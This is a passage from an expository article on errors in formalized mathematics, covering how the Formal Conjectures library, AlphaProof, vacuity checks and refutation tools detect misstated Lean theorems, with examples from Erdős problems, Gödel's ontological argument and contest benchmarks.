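The omission matters for a stronger version of the problem, in which any n vertices must include some fixed fraction with no edges between them. Another Google DeepMind model solved that version with a graph whose vertices are pairs (x, y) from an ordered set, with x < y, and whose edges join (x, y) to (y, z). If each element of the ordered set is coloured red or blue at random, the pairs with a red first element and a blue second one have no edges between them, because a shared element would have to be both colours. On average, these pairs make up a quarter of any n pairs. But the proof that the graph needs ℵ₁ colours assumes the continuum hypothesis and starts with an ordered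 set of more than ℵ₁ elements, so the graph has too many vertices for the intended problem.

Feng and colleagues regard problem 75 as non-trivial even in its flawed form, and they discovered the missing condition only after consulting outside experts. They contrast it with problem 124, where the flaw was more obvious because the solution followed trivially from known results.

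## The Formal Conjectures library: routine attempts to prove and refute its statements

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus to solve problems and found faulty statements along the way. The maintainers of Formal Conjectures also use provers specifically to look for such statements. They do this because, as one maintainer said in the talk *The Formal Conjectures repo* (Firsching, 2025), a statement is probably misformalized if a prover can trivially prove it or its negation.

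An easy proof is not always a sign that a theorem was stated wrongly. In *Discussion*, the thread that accompanied the library's launch, Firsching (2025) expected `decide` or another simple tactic to settle some open statements, because the library also includes minor variants of famous problems that perhaps nobody has tried.

### From submission to correction

A contributor writes a Lean file with the statement, a link to its source, and tags for its subject and category, such as "open" or "solved". Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute* requires that the whole project still compile. Another person then reviews the file.

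Review is especially important because some contributors let a language model write the first draft. Alex Kontorovich did this in June 2025 with the Bateman–Horn conjecture, which predicts how often polynomials take prime values. Kevin Buzzard objected in the launch thread that such drafts need such careful checking that it is unclear whether using them saves any work. Kontorovich replied that editing is much easier than composing, and that the draft would be reviewed anyway.

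The maintainers run AlphaProof on each submission before merging it. Their original plan, described in the library's README, was to review submissions carefully by hand and run AlphaProof only periodically. They still do periodic runs, in which AlphaProof tries to prove and refute statements across the library. Repeating the attempts makes sense because a newer prover may expose an error that an older one missed. It also takes little compute. The shorter of two search settings in the library's published evaluation takes about three minutes on one of Google's AI chips, so one attempt at each of the library's 7,559 statements would take one chip about 380 hours.

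People then inspect every success. The paper *Formal Conjectures* reports that these inspections have "primarily" revealed misformalizations. But some successes are real. Erdős problem 730 is about pairs of numbers n and m for which (2n choose n) and (2m choose m) have the same prime divisors. Some of these pairs, such as 87 and 88, are consecutive. AlphaProof refuted a remark about the problem with the pair 10003 and 10005, which Firsching presented as a genuine counterexample. This pair is not a degenerate case like the zeros and empty sets that usually refute a faulty statement.

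If a success exposes an error, somebody corrects the Lean code. Firsching considered such a correction, even of a typo, enough to earn a place on the library's list of authors. If the error is in the informal text, the maintainers also report it to the source, as they did with Erdős problem 978, so that the next person to formalize the problem doesn't copy it.

### How AlphaProof attempts a refutation

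*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as a neural network that proposes tactics, combined with a search through the resulting proof states. To try to refute a statement, the system replaces the goal with its negation.

Before negating a statement, AlphaProof has to move all variables and hypotheses back into it. Take the earlier claim that a − b + b = a for all natural numbers a and b. If AlphaProof negated only the equation, it would have to prove that a − b + b differs from a for every a and b, which is false when b is 0. The correct negation is that the equation fails for at least one pair, and the counterexample given earlier is enough to prove it.

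Some misstated problems in the library were no harder to refute. Problem 58 on Ben Green's list asks whether two sets of whole numbers from 1 to N, each with at least N^0.49 elements, must have a composite number among their pairwise sums. Green meant large N, but an early Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. For N = 1, both sets can only be {1}, and the only sum is 2, which is prime.

AlphaProof learned to refute statements during training. Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into around 80 million Lean statements, and the training system randomly chose whether AlphaProof should try to prove or refute each one. Unfaithful translations could still serve as exercises, and Hubert and colleagues note that AlphaProof often settled them quickly. This supports Firsching's rule, but we would also need to know how often AlphaProof settled faithful translations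 just as quickly.

A quick search does not refute every false statement. For each problem at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad that asked for an answer, a language model generated 500 candidates, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. It refuted 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6, the hardest in the competition.

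### The 291 corrections

*Formal Conjectures* sorts 291 corrected misformalizations into the six types introduced earlier.

| Type | Corrections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | 9 | 3.1% |
| Semantic | 103 | 35.4% |
| Misrepresentation | 140 | 48.1% |
| Implicit conventions | 23 | 7.9% |
| Reporting | 15 | 5.2% |
| Mathematical | 1 | 0.3% |

The first three types are translation errors and make up 87% of the total. Almost half of all corrections were for misrepresentations, such as a wrong quantifier or a dropped hypothesis. A formalizer who knew all the unexpected behavior of Lean's arithmetic could still make these mistakes.

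The paper does not report how many of the 291 errors were exposed by provers and how many were noticed by people reading the statements, so we can't calculate how much the proof attempts add to ordinary review. The table is also a poor guide to the kinds of errors that remain, because it omits errors that neither method catches. A prover is most likely to expose an error that makes a statement trivial or false, and reviewers rarely notice errors in the source.

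Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, give a higher count of 511 merged fixes by 2 October 2026. They evidently count differently, because they put the library's size at 3,604 statements, less than half Google DeepMind's figure from the following month.

In their own project, they translated the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand, reviewed each translation in depth, and then had language models audit the results. They encouraged the models in the prompt to look for a simpler proof or disproof as a sign of misformalization. Despite the earlier review, the audit found mistakes in the formalizations of 11 papers. Another seven papers had themselves left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

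One of the seven theorems bounds a probability threshold by an expression containing the factor log ℓ, where ℓ is a whole number that measures the size of certain sets. If ℓ = 1, the bound is 0 even though the threshold is positive. A search for a refutation could easily find this case, but an expert reading the paper would assume ℓ ≥ 2 without thinking about it.

The omissions account for seven of the audit's 18 findings, whereas in Formal Conjectures, implicit conventions and source errors together account for only 39 of the 291 corrections. The auditing models could compare the Lean code with the full papers, which may explain part of the difference. After Browning and colleagues released the corrected statements, provers proved 40 of the 50 within about six weeks, and nobody reported another misformalization.

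### An audit of 100 statements

The best evidence about the errors remaining in Formal Conjectures is the audit mentioned earlier, which found 14 of 100 statements unfaithful. With a random sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 22%. Even 8% of the current library would be about 600 statements, twice the number of classified corrections. This extrapolation is rough because the library has grown quickly and simple supporting statements are presumably less prone to error than research problems.

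The table groups the 14 by the effect of the error. At most two statements were open to a trivial shortcut.

| Effect of the error | Statements | Could an easy proof reveal it? | Could a refutation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different problem, no easier | 7 | No | Not easily |
| Unprovable | 4 | No | Yes, if the statement is false |
| Weaker than intended | 3 | For at most two | No |

A refutation can't show that a statement is weaker than intended, because refuting the weaker claim also refutes the intended one. The four unprovable statements are the obvious ones to try to refute. But a statement can be unprovable without being false if Lean's axioms don't settle it either way, as with some claims about infinite sets.

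Easy proofs and refutations together could therefore reveal at most six of the 14 errors. The other eight or more would leave a problem about as hard as the intended one. The maintainers inspect every success, so they might notice such an error after a prover had solved the problem, but until then a person has to find it by reading.

AlphaProof also attempted these 100 statements and refuted none, so it did not expose any of the four unprovable ones. It probably did try to refute them, because the search that Hubert and colleagues describe ends when it finds either a proof or a refutation, and *Formal Conjectures* is unlikely to report a refutation rate of zero for runs that could not produce a refutation. The paper's description of the setup gives 1,000 or 16,000 simulated search steps per attempt, with ten attempts at each setting, but not how much of this effort went into refutation.

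Earlier runs may also have removed the easy cases, so the zero result is only weak evidence against routine refutation. It does mean that a statement can be unprovable even if repeated attempts of up to 48 minutes on one chip fail to refute it.

### Easy statements that test a definition

A prover that cannot settle a famous conjecture may still easily prove a simple fact about the same definition, so the library includes test statements, which the README compares to unit tests in software. Contributors who introduce a definition are asked to prove a few basic facts about it.

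Ramanujan's tau function is a good example. The number τ(n) is the coefficient of Xⁿ in the infinite product

X · (1 − X)²⁴ · (1 − X²)²⁴ · (1 − X³)²⁴ · …

Expanding the first factors gives X − 24X² + …, so τ(2) = −24. The library's definition uses Mathlib's infinite product, which takes the junk value 1 if the product doesn't converge. The whole expression would then reduce to X, and τ(n) would be 0 for every n above 1.

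Pierre Deligne proved the deep theorem that |τ(p)| is at most 2p^(11/2) for every prime p. With the junk value, τ(p) would always be 0, so the theorem would be trivial. Derrick Lehmer's conjecture that τ(n) is never 0 would be just as trivial to refute. A prover could also refute the test τ(2) = −24, which would show that the error is in the definition.

The product converges because each coefficient depends on only finitely many factors, but this still needs a proof in Lean. In June 2025, the library contained both the convergence claim and the value of τ(2) without proofs. An unproved test gives no assurance, but it is an easy target for a prover. By May 2026, the library had 2,615 statements. It included 467 tests, 390 of them with proofs, and 155 statements that develop the basic theory of new definitions, 140 of them with proofs.

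Firsching explained in the launch thread that the library also includes solved variants of open problems, partly to stress-test definitions. If a prover refutes the Lean version of a known theorem, that version must contain an error. The faulty definition of polynomial growth, for instance, would have failed a test as simple as "the integers have polynomial growth".

Paul Lezeau, another maintainer, suggested checking statements by proving that one conjecture implies another. For example, the Bateman–Horn conjecture implies Schinzel's hypothesis H, which says that suitable polynomials simultaneously take prime values at infinitely many integers. If a step that is immediate on paper fails in Lean, one of the statements probably has an extra or missing condition. This check requires no progress on either conjecture, so it could catch an error even when the misstated problem is as hard as the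 original. But it can miss the error if both statements rely on the same wrong definition, because the implication may still hold.

Tests of a definition also do not check how a statement uses it. The error in problem 944, for example, was in the quantifier over the set of vertices, so even thorough tests of the graph property would have missed it.

### Frozen versions

Constant corrections to the library make provers hard to compare, because two systems tested a few months apart may have attempted different statements under the same name. The maintainers therefore publish numbered snapshots and never change them. If somebody finds a misformalization in a snapshot, the correction goes into the next numbered version.

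A snapshot also fixes the version of Mathlib, because an update can change a statement's meaning even if nobody edits the statement, or add a theorem that makes a problem much easier.

The maintainers have also drawn two random sets of 100 statements for evaluations, one from the open problems and one from everything else. Each set keeps the same problems across versions, but the wording of a problem may change when somebody corrects it. Reproducing a score therefore requires both the name of the set and the version of the snapshot.

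A drawback of this policy is that known errors stay in old snapshots. If four of 100 statements are unprovable, no prover can prove more than 96, while weakened statements may raise scores. For a second set of open problems, the maintainers chose important statements that they were confident were correct. This selection should make successes on the set easier to interpret, but it also means that the set's error rate cannot be used to estimate the rate in the rest of the library.

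## Contradictory hypotheses: hardware checks, Gödel's ontological argument and CombiBench

When a statement's hypotheses contradict each other, attempts to refute it, like those AlphaProof makes on Formal Conjectures, cannot reveal the error, because a refutation would need an example that satisfies all the hypotheses. An easy proof can reveal the error if somebody notices that the proof does not depend on the conclusion. Engineers at IBM automated the search for such errors in hardware specifications in the 1990s, and in 2013 a prover found one in Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. Similar checks now exist for Lean.

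### Why anything follows from a contradiction

Suppose the hypotheses of a theorem imply some claim P and also its negation. From P we can infer "P or Q" for any claim Q. Since P is false as well, Q has to be true. The content of Q plays no part in this argument, so it works for every conclusion, including false ones. Lean needs one line:

```
example (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : 0 < x) : x ^ 2 = 7 :=
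  absurd h₁ (lt_asymm h₂)
```

Here `lt_asymm` turns 0 < x into the claim that x is not less than 0. Then `absurd` uses a claim and its negation to prove any goal. The same line would prove that x² is not 7, or that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes.

A prover can therefore prove a research problem stated with contradictory hypotheses without solving the intended problem. The difficulty is usually in the conclusion, which no longer matters, and some routine tactics look for contradictions among the hypotheses anyway. In this example `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, would finish the proof without being told which hypotheses contradict each other. The prover still has to find the contradiction, which is easy when one hypothesis is x < 0 and another is 0 < x, but took about forty years in Gödel's case.

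Contradictory hypotheses are a mistake when the theorem is supposed to describe something that exists, but they can be legitimate in a proof by contradiction. The usual proof that √2 is irrational, for example, starts from the assumption that a² = 2b² for positive whole numbers a and b, and a formal version may state its intermediate steps as lemmas with this impossible hypothesis.

### Hardware specifications that pass vacuously

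A model checker examines every possible run of a hardware design and determines whether a given property holds in all of them. If a mistake in the design prevents any request from being made, no run violates the property "every request is eventually granted". The model checker then reports a pass, as it would for a design that handles requests correctly.

Ilan Beer, Shoham Ben-David, Cindy Eisner and Yoav Rodeh of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa described an automatic check for such vacuous passes in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997). By their definition, a property passes vacuously in a given design if it holds and would still hold with some part of it replaced by any other formula. In the blocked design, "granted" is such a part, because there are no requests and so any other outcome would do as well. The definition also covers cases without contradictory hypotheses,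 such as a design that grants access continually, where "request" makes no difference. The mathematical counterpart is a hypothesis that a proof never uses.

Engineers can't try every replacement for "granted", but they only need to try a claim that is always false. The modified property, "every request is eventually followed by something impossible", can hold only if there are no requests. If the model checker accepts it, the original pass was vacuous. Otherwise, the model checker prints a run that contains a request and violates the modified property. Since the original property holds in that run too, the run gives the engineer an example of a request that the design grants. Beer and colleagues showed that a single extra check of this kind is sufficient for a restricted class of properties.

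In their experience, typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification, or the model of the design's surroundings. This summarizes practice at one company and comes without a published count. Still, it is plausible that no cases were harmless, because nobody specifies how a circuit should answer requests unless requests are supposed to occur.

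### Gödel's empty essence

Gödel's manuscript of 1970 derives the necessary existence of a God-like being from its possibility. The argument uses modal logic, which evaluates statements at possible worlds. A statement is necessary at a world if it is true at every world accessible from there. Gödel leaves the notion of a "positive" property undefined and restricts it with axioms. Three of them are enough for a contradiction:

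- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Any property that a positive property entails is also positive. (One property entails another if, necessarily, everything that has the first has the second.)
- Necessary existence is positive.

Necessary existence is in turn defined in terms of essence. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) explains that Gödel's manuscript calls a property an essence of x if it entails all of x's properties. The manuscript leaves out a clause one would expect, that x itself has the property. A being then exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, there is necessarily something that has that essence.

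The omission allows empty properties, such as being different from oneself, to count as essences. Nothing has this property, so it entails every property, and by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. If some being existed necessarily, every accessible world would therefore have to contain something different from itself, which is impossible if at least one world is accessible. So if every world has access to some world, nothing exists necessarily in any world. Necessary existence is then an empty property too, so it entails every property. It is also positive, by the third axiom, so by the second axiom every property is positive, including both being red and not being red, which contradicts the first axiom.

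The remaining case is a world from which no world is accessible. Every claim of the form "necessarily …" holds there vacuously, so any property entails any other, and again all properties are positive.

The contradiction therefore does not depend on which worlds are accessible from which. Benzmüller (2026) confirms this with a Lean proof in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*. The proof assumes that there is at least one world. If there were none, all the axioms would be vacuously true.

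The logician Dana Scott added the missing clause while transcribing Gödel's notes. In Scott's version, an essence of x must be a property that x has, so an empty property is no longer an essence of anything. A small example shows that this removes the contradiction. The example has a single world, accessible from itself, that contains a single being g, and a property is positive if g has it. Then exactly one of any property and its negation is positive, and whatever a positive property entails is positive. All of g's essences are now properties of g, so the only world contains something that has them. Thus g exists necessarily, and necessary existence is positive. Scott's other axioms also hold, because g has every positive property, which makes being God-like positive, and because with only one world, whatever is positive is necessarily positive. With Gödel's definition, the same example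 violates the third axiom, because the empty property would be an essence of g.

Consistent axioms may still not express what their author intended. Kirchner and colleagues note that Scott's version still implies "modal collapse", meaning that everything true is necessarily true. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had already pointed this out, and provers confirmed it.

### How LEO-II found the contradiction

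The manuscript became known in the early 1970s and was much discussed. According to *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2016), nobody noticed the contradiction until the prover LEO-II detected it automatically in 2013. The decisive step was to consider the property of being different from oneself. Kirchner and colleagues call this step "blind-guessing" because LEO-II substituted the property for a variable without first matching it to other formulas in the proof. A person reading the definition of essence thinks of properties that things have, and has little reason to try one that nothing has.

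Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo found the prover's refutation time-consuming to understand and verify, and had to reconstruct it in another proof assistant, Isabelle. So a prover may quickly show that something is wrong with a set of axioms, while people need much longer to work out what.

Accounts differ on how much LEO-II contributed. Benzmüller (2022), in *Odifreddi*, a mailing-list thread about Gödel's proof, wrote that the inconsistency was new as far as Benzmüller knew, and asked for any earlier reference. Chow (2022), in the same thread, replied that people already knew that the literal argument had a problem, and how to repair it. On this view, LEO-II showed how bad the problem was. The two accounts are compatible, since Scott's extra clause had repaired the definition decades earlier without anybody proving that the original axioms contradicted each other. The difference matters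 to anyone who relies on a proof from those axioms, because a gap only leaves the conclusion unproved, whereas contradictory axioms also prove its opposite.

The central theorem in Gödel's version, that a God-like being exists necessarily if it is possible, is suspiciously easy to prove. A God-like being has every positive property, including necessary existence, which, as shown above, requires a world from which no world is accessible. If every world is accessible from itself, there is no such world, so a God-like being is impossible and the theorem is vacuously true.

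Benzmüller's Lean proof of this step uses only two assumptions: that necessary existence is positive, and that every world is accessible from itself. In Scott's version, proving that a God-like being necessarily exists requires accessibility to be symmetric, meaning that if one world is accessible from another, the reverse also holds. The model finder Nitpick found a counterexample when symmetry was not assumed. A proof of Gödel's version that did not use symmetry could have alerted a reader to the problem.

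Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, which makes this kind of comparison practical. An axiom missing from the list is certainly unnecessary, but the list describes only one proof and may include axioms that another proof could avoid. Benzmüller's first proof of the contradiction also used the assumption that at least one individual exists, but only because a call to `simp` happened to use it, and a later proof did without it.

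Benzmüller also turned the steps of the argument's variants into 294 theorems and gave them to six automated provers. Three of the variants use Gödel's original axioms, which are inconsistent, and account for 24 of the theorems. With ten seconds per theorem on one processor core, at least one prover proved each of the 24. The provers together proved 203 (75%) of the 270 theorems from consistent versions. A higher success rate for the inconsistent versions is what one would expect, but the two groups contain different theorems, so the gap may not be due only to the contradiction.

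Some provers found the contradiction slowly or not at all. The prover E derived it in all three versions, but needed at least 8 seconds for each. An updated LEO-II derived it in one version within ten seconds and in all three within a minute. In older formulations of the same problem, the 2013 version of LEO-II succeeded three times out of three within ten seconds, but Satallax, another prover from that year, never did. So a failed search for a contradiction does not show that the axioms are consistent, even when there are only a handful of them.

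### A minimal period of zero

Contradictory hypotheses in Lean benchmarks are often much simpler. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a case from an early version of the combinatorics benchmark CombiBench. The problem, from the shortlist for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns an infinite periodic word made of the letters a and b. A finite, nonempty word U is ubiquitous if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all occur in the infinite word. The task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words if the minimal period N is greater than 2ⁿ.

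For example, the word …aabaabaab… has minimal period 3, which is greater than 2¹, so the theorem implies that there is at least one ubiquitous word. The single letter a is ubiquitous because aa, ab and ba all occur.

A period is a number of places by which one can shift the word without changing it. The formalizer expressed minimality by requiring that no smaller natural number be a period:

```
-- before
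∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N'
-- after
∀ N', 0 < N' → N' < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W N'
```

Shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so 0 is a period of every word. Since n is at least 1, N is greater than 2, and the first version of the hypothesis therefore applies to 0. It requires that 0 not be a period, so no word satisfies it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues outline a proof that first shows that N is positive. The faulty hypothesis then implies that 0 is not a period, but 0 is a period, and the conclusion follows from this contradiction. Because the argument does not involve ubiquitous subwords, it would also prove that the word has none, or a million of them. The second version, which can be read as "no smaller *positive* number is a period", restores the contest problem.

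The contradiction is hard to see because each hypothesis looks like a reasonable translation. On paper, readers take "minimal period" to mean the smallest positive period without being told to exclude 0. The definition of polynomial growth in Formal Conjectures had a similar error at 0.

Another example in the study, from the benchmark FormalMATH, is vacuous in all cases but one. The contest problem takes positive numbers a₁ < a₂ < … < aₙ and adds the convention that aₙ₊₁ means a₁, so that an inequality can wrap around from the last number to the first. The Lean version has a list of n + 1 numbers and requires the whole list to be strictly increasing and its last number to equal its first. These requirements contradict each other for n ≥ 1, but for n = 0 the list has only one entry and satisfies both. Unless another hypothesis excludes n = 0, the hypotheses are therefore consistent, so a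 prover has to treat that case separately, and a check that looks only for contradictory hypotheses would miss the error.

### What an audit of five benchmarks found

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also searched automatically for defects in 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. One of their checkers looks for vacuous statements by using the tactics `omega` and `simp` to try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. This does not require a proof of the theorem, so the checker can run before any prover has attempted the problems.

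The checkers produced 4,833 findings across 10,318 problems. For 398 of these findings, the study reports a mechanical certificate that something is wrong, such as a counterexample, a contradiction among the hypotheses or an improper axiom. It gives no separate total for vacuous statements, and we cannot calculate one from the published categories because a statement can appear in several of them.

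Of the 398, 199 are axioms in ProverBench, a benchmark of contest and textbook problems, rather than translation errors. As with `sorry`, a prover could cite such an axiom instead of proving the claim. A false axiom would be worse than a faulty theorem because it would make every statement in the file provable, as Gödel's axioms did.

Most of the other findings are warnings. The largest group consists of 1,518 possible divisions by zero, where the checker could not prove that the denominator was nonzero. Sometimes the denominator is nonzero for a reason the checker does not recognize. When a language model reviewed warnings of three kinds for ProverBench, it dismissed 35% of them. The totals also count some problems repeatedly. Two of the 13 versions contain the same corrected translations of miniF2F, split differently into training and test sets, and each contributes the same 74 findings.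 Dividing 4,833 or 398 by the number of problems therefore does not give an error rate for Lean benchmarks.

### Replacing the goal

`omega` and `simp` find only shallow contradictions. If a prover has already produced a proof, there is another way to test whether the hypotheses are contradictory. One keeps the hypotheses and the proof, replaces the conclusion with a proposition about which nothing is known, and lets Lean check the file again. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, call this proposition `VacQ`. For the example from the beginning, the result is

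```
example (VacQ : Prop) (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : 0 < x) : VacQ :=
  absurd h₁ (lt_asymm h₂)
```

Lean accepts the file. Since `VacQ` could be any proposition, including a false one, the hypotheses must be contradictory. An ordinary proof would fail with `VacQ` as its conclusion, because its last step proves a particular equation or inequality, not `VacQ`.

The idea resembles the IBM check, which also replaced the part of the property that ought to matter. A model checker can decide automatically whether the modified property holds, but in Lean somebody would have to search for a new proof, so Mei and Douglas reuse the old one.

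They developed the check while translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work published by the US standards institute NIST, with the help of language models. One entry concerns the Fresnel integral C(z), the integral of cos(πt²/2) from 0 to z, for complex z. In the first quadrant, where the real and imaginary parts are both positive, C has infinitely many zeros z₁, z₂, …, which the library arranges by increasing absolute value. The entry gives approximate formulas for their real and imaginary parts. The Lean version described the sequence with four hypotheses:

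```
(hzero : ∀ n, cfresnelC (z n) = 0)
(hquad : ∀ n, 0 < (z n).re ∧ 0 < (z n).im)
(hmono : StrictMono (fun n ↦ (z n).re))
(hall : ∀ w : ℂ, cfresnelC w = 0 → 0 < w.re → 0 < w.im → ∃ n, z n = w)
```

The third orders the zeros by their real parts instead of their absolute values. In the fourth, the sequence includes every zero in the quadrant.

These two conditions are incompatible. The zeros of C are symmetric about the diagonal, so if x + iy is a zero, so is y + ix. By the library's formulas, the hundredth zero is roughly 20 + 0.07i, and later ones are even closer to the real axis. Their mirror images, such as 0.07 + 20i, therefore have real parts as close to 0 as we like. But a sequence with increasing real parts starts with its smallest real part, so it cannot include all of these zeros.

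Correcting the order would not repair the statement. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a list of all the zeros in the quadrant cannot have strictly increasing absolute values either. If the order allowed ties, the hypotheses would be consistent but the conclusion would be false, because half the zeros would have tiny real parts instead of the large ones in the formula. The library's formulas describe only one zero from each mirrored pair, so a faithful Lean version would need to restrict the list, for instance to zeros below the diagonal.

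Language models had compared the faulty version with the source and judged it faithful, and Lean had accepted a proof. Somebody found the error when reviewing that proof, which led Mei and Douglas to add the automatic check. When they later compared several methods on this entry, only the new check flagged it. The contradiction depends on where the zeros of C lie, so a prover could not have finished with one routine tactic. The warning sign was that the proof did not need its conclusion, which can happen in a long proof as well as a short one.

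### False alarms and misses

The full vacuity check first tries standard methods such as `rfl` and `simp` on the statement. (`rfl` proves an equation whose two sides are the same by definition.) If a proof is available, the check then replaces the goal. Mei and Douglas applied it to three existing collections of statements: the one from *Beyond Compilation*, the undergraduate benchmark ProofNet, and RLM25, which consists of statements from research-level Lean projects. They had experts review the flagged statements that the collections treated as correct.

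| Collection | Flagged | Already labelled incorrect | Newly found defects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Compilation* | 23 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| ProofNet | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| RLM25 | 12 | no labels | 4 | 8 |

Of the 39 flags, 21 were false alarms. The other 18 did not necessarily indicate vacuity, since a statement labelled incorrect may have some other error.

The false alarms are little evidence of how reliable goal replacement is, because the first two collections contain no proofs and the check could only try the standard methods there. Those methods also prove plenty of correct statements, such as an identity that follows directly from a definition. Firsching expected the same of some statements in Formal Conjectures. But if a proof still works after its goal is replaced, the hypotheses are contradictory, unless the proof relies on `sorry` or an improper axiom. A reviewer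 then only has to decide whether the contradiction is intentional, as in a lemma for the irrationality of √2.

Mei and Douglas also planted errors in correct statements to see which methods would detect them. In 20 cases they inserted impossible hypotheses. The vacuity check flagged none of these, probably because the altered statements came without proofs, which left only the standard methods. Their numerical check, which evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points, also missed all 20, as expected, since no point satisfies an impossible hypothesis.

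Having language models read the statements worked much better. GPT-5.5 flagged all 20, and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 19. But both models had accepted the Fresnel entry, so planted contradictions may be easier to spot than accidental ones. A method's success on planted contradictions is therefore not a good estimate of how many real ones it would catch.

Even with a finished proof, goal replacement can miss a vacuous statement. The Fresnel entry's conclusion makes one claim about real parts and another about imaginary parts. A prover might first split the two claims, then derive the contradiction separately for each. With `VacQ` in place of the conclusion, there is nothing to split, so the proof fails at its first step and the check reports no problem. A prover might also find a proof that never uses the contradictory hypotheses, which would fail the replacement too. Deriving a contradiction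 directly from the hypotheses, as Ammanamanchi and colleagues try to do, avoids both problems, but the prover then has to find the contradiction without a proof to start from.

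## Proving the negation: Ax-Prover, FaithformBench and earlier filters

Replacing the goal exposes a statement that is true only because its hypotheses contradict each other. A statement that is false although the intended claim is true can be caught by proving its negation. Formal Conjectures was not the first project to try this. In 2024, DeepSeek-Prover searched for proofs of the negations of machine-translated statements, and a year later the FormalMATH benchmark used refutation as a filter. A refutation that Lean accepts proves that the formal statement is false. It is much less clear how many bad statements the test misses, and what to conclude when nobody knows whether the intended claim is true.

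### One example is enough

Most theorems claim that everything satisfying certain hypotheses also satisfies a conclusion. One counterexample, which satisfies the hypotheses but not the conclusion, refutes such a claim. If a translator forgets to exclude an extreme case, that case is often a counterexample.

Sometimes a larger part of the problem goes missing, as in a case from Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*. One step of a solution concerns the three roots r, s and t of x³ + 3x − 1 and states that r³ + s³ + t³ = 3. This is correct, because each root satisfies r³ = 1 − 3r and the roots add up to 0. Herald, a language model that translates mathematics into Lean, kept only the fact that the product of the roots is 1:

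```
theorem cubes (r s t : ℂ) (h : r * s * t = 1) : r ^ 3 + s ^ 3 + t ^ 3 = 3
```

A prover refuted this with r = 1 and s = t = −1. Their product is 1, but their cubes add up to −1.

A counterexample also helps to find the missing condition. If the translator drops one of a theorem's hypotheses, any counterexample to the shortened version must violate that hypothesis, because otherwise the original theorem would apply to it. A maintainer can therefore look for an unstated condition that the counterexample breaks. Here, 1 is not a root of the polynomial, and 1 − 1 − 1 is not 0, which suggests two repairs. Requiring r, s and t to be roots of the polynomial restores the original step. Adding only r + s + t = 0 also produces a true theorem, since the cubes then add up to 3rst, but it is more general than the original, and no counterexample remains to reveal the difference.

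In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same fact to train language models. They removed hypotheses from proved theorems to make about 575,000 candidate problems, then asked the models for counterexamples. A model that could not solve a problem still earned partial credit for finding something that violated the dropped hypothesis. Some problems have no counterexample, because a theorem may hold without a hypothesis that one of its proofs uses.

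The training helped because ordinary provers are trained mostly on proofs of true theorems, whereas a refutation requires guessing an unusual case and then proving that it is a counterexample. After training, the model's first-attempt success rate was 47% to 74% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest competitor's. Older tools such as Nitpick and its Lean counterpart Plausible look for counterexamples by random testing or with logic solvers, but Li and colleagues note that these tools struggle with the more complex logic of advanced mathematics.

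### Where the negation sign goes

A Lean theorem lists its variables and hypotheses before the colon. Like AlphaProof, any refutation tool has to move them into the statement before negating it:

```
theorem not_cubes :
  ¬ ∀ (r s t : ℂ), r * s * t = 1 → r ^ 3 + s ^ 3 + t ^ 3 = 3
```

Two other formulas look like reasonable negations but test something else. In the table, H stands for the hypotheses and C for the conclusion.

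| Formula | Meaning | Truth value for `cubes` |
|---|---|---|
| `¬ ∀ x, H x → C x` | Some x satisfies H but not C. | True, because of 1, −1, −1 |
| `∀ x, H x → ¬ C x` | No x that satisfies H satisfies C. | False, because of 1, 1, 1 |
| `∃ x, H x → ¬ C x` | Some x violates H or C. | True, because of 0, 0, 0 |

The second formula is usually too strong, so a prover that tries to prove it will miss many false statements. It can also give a false alarm, because when the hypotheses contradict each other, both the formula and the original theorem are vacuously true.

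The third formula is too weak. The numbers 0, 0, 0 satisfy it only because their product is not 1, which has no bearing on the theorem. By this test, almost every correct theorem with a hypothesis would count as false.

A tool that reads only the theorem itself can also miss variables declared elsewhere in the file, such as the vertex set V in the faulty version of Erdős problem 944. If the negation doesn't cover the quantifier over V, it requires the claim to fail for every V, even though a single-point V is enough to refute the theorem.

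### Four primes that add up to 17

*Ax-Prover* (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that gives a general-purpose language model access to Lean's error messages and to search tools for Mathlib. They tested it on 300 problems from NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection of about 104,000 contest problems. Language models had translated about four fifths of the collection into Lean.

In one of the Lean statements, four different primes below 100 must each be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 9, and the conclusion to be proved is that they add up to 190. The only primes on that list are 2, 3, 5 and 7, which add up to 17.

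The eight values were evidently meant as digits. Suppose we use each of them once to form four two-digit primes. No such prime ends in 2, 4, 5 or 6, so these must be the tens digits, and 1, 3, 7 and 9 are the last digits. The sum is then 10 × (2 + 4 + 5 + 6) + (1 + 3 + 7 + 9) = 190 for any pairing. One solution is 23, 41, 59 and 67. The translator applied the list to the primes instead of their digits but kept the condition "below 100", which is pointless for numbers that are at most 9 and could have alerted a reader.

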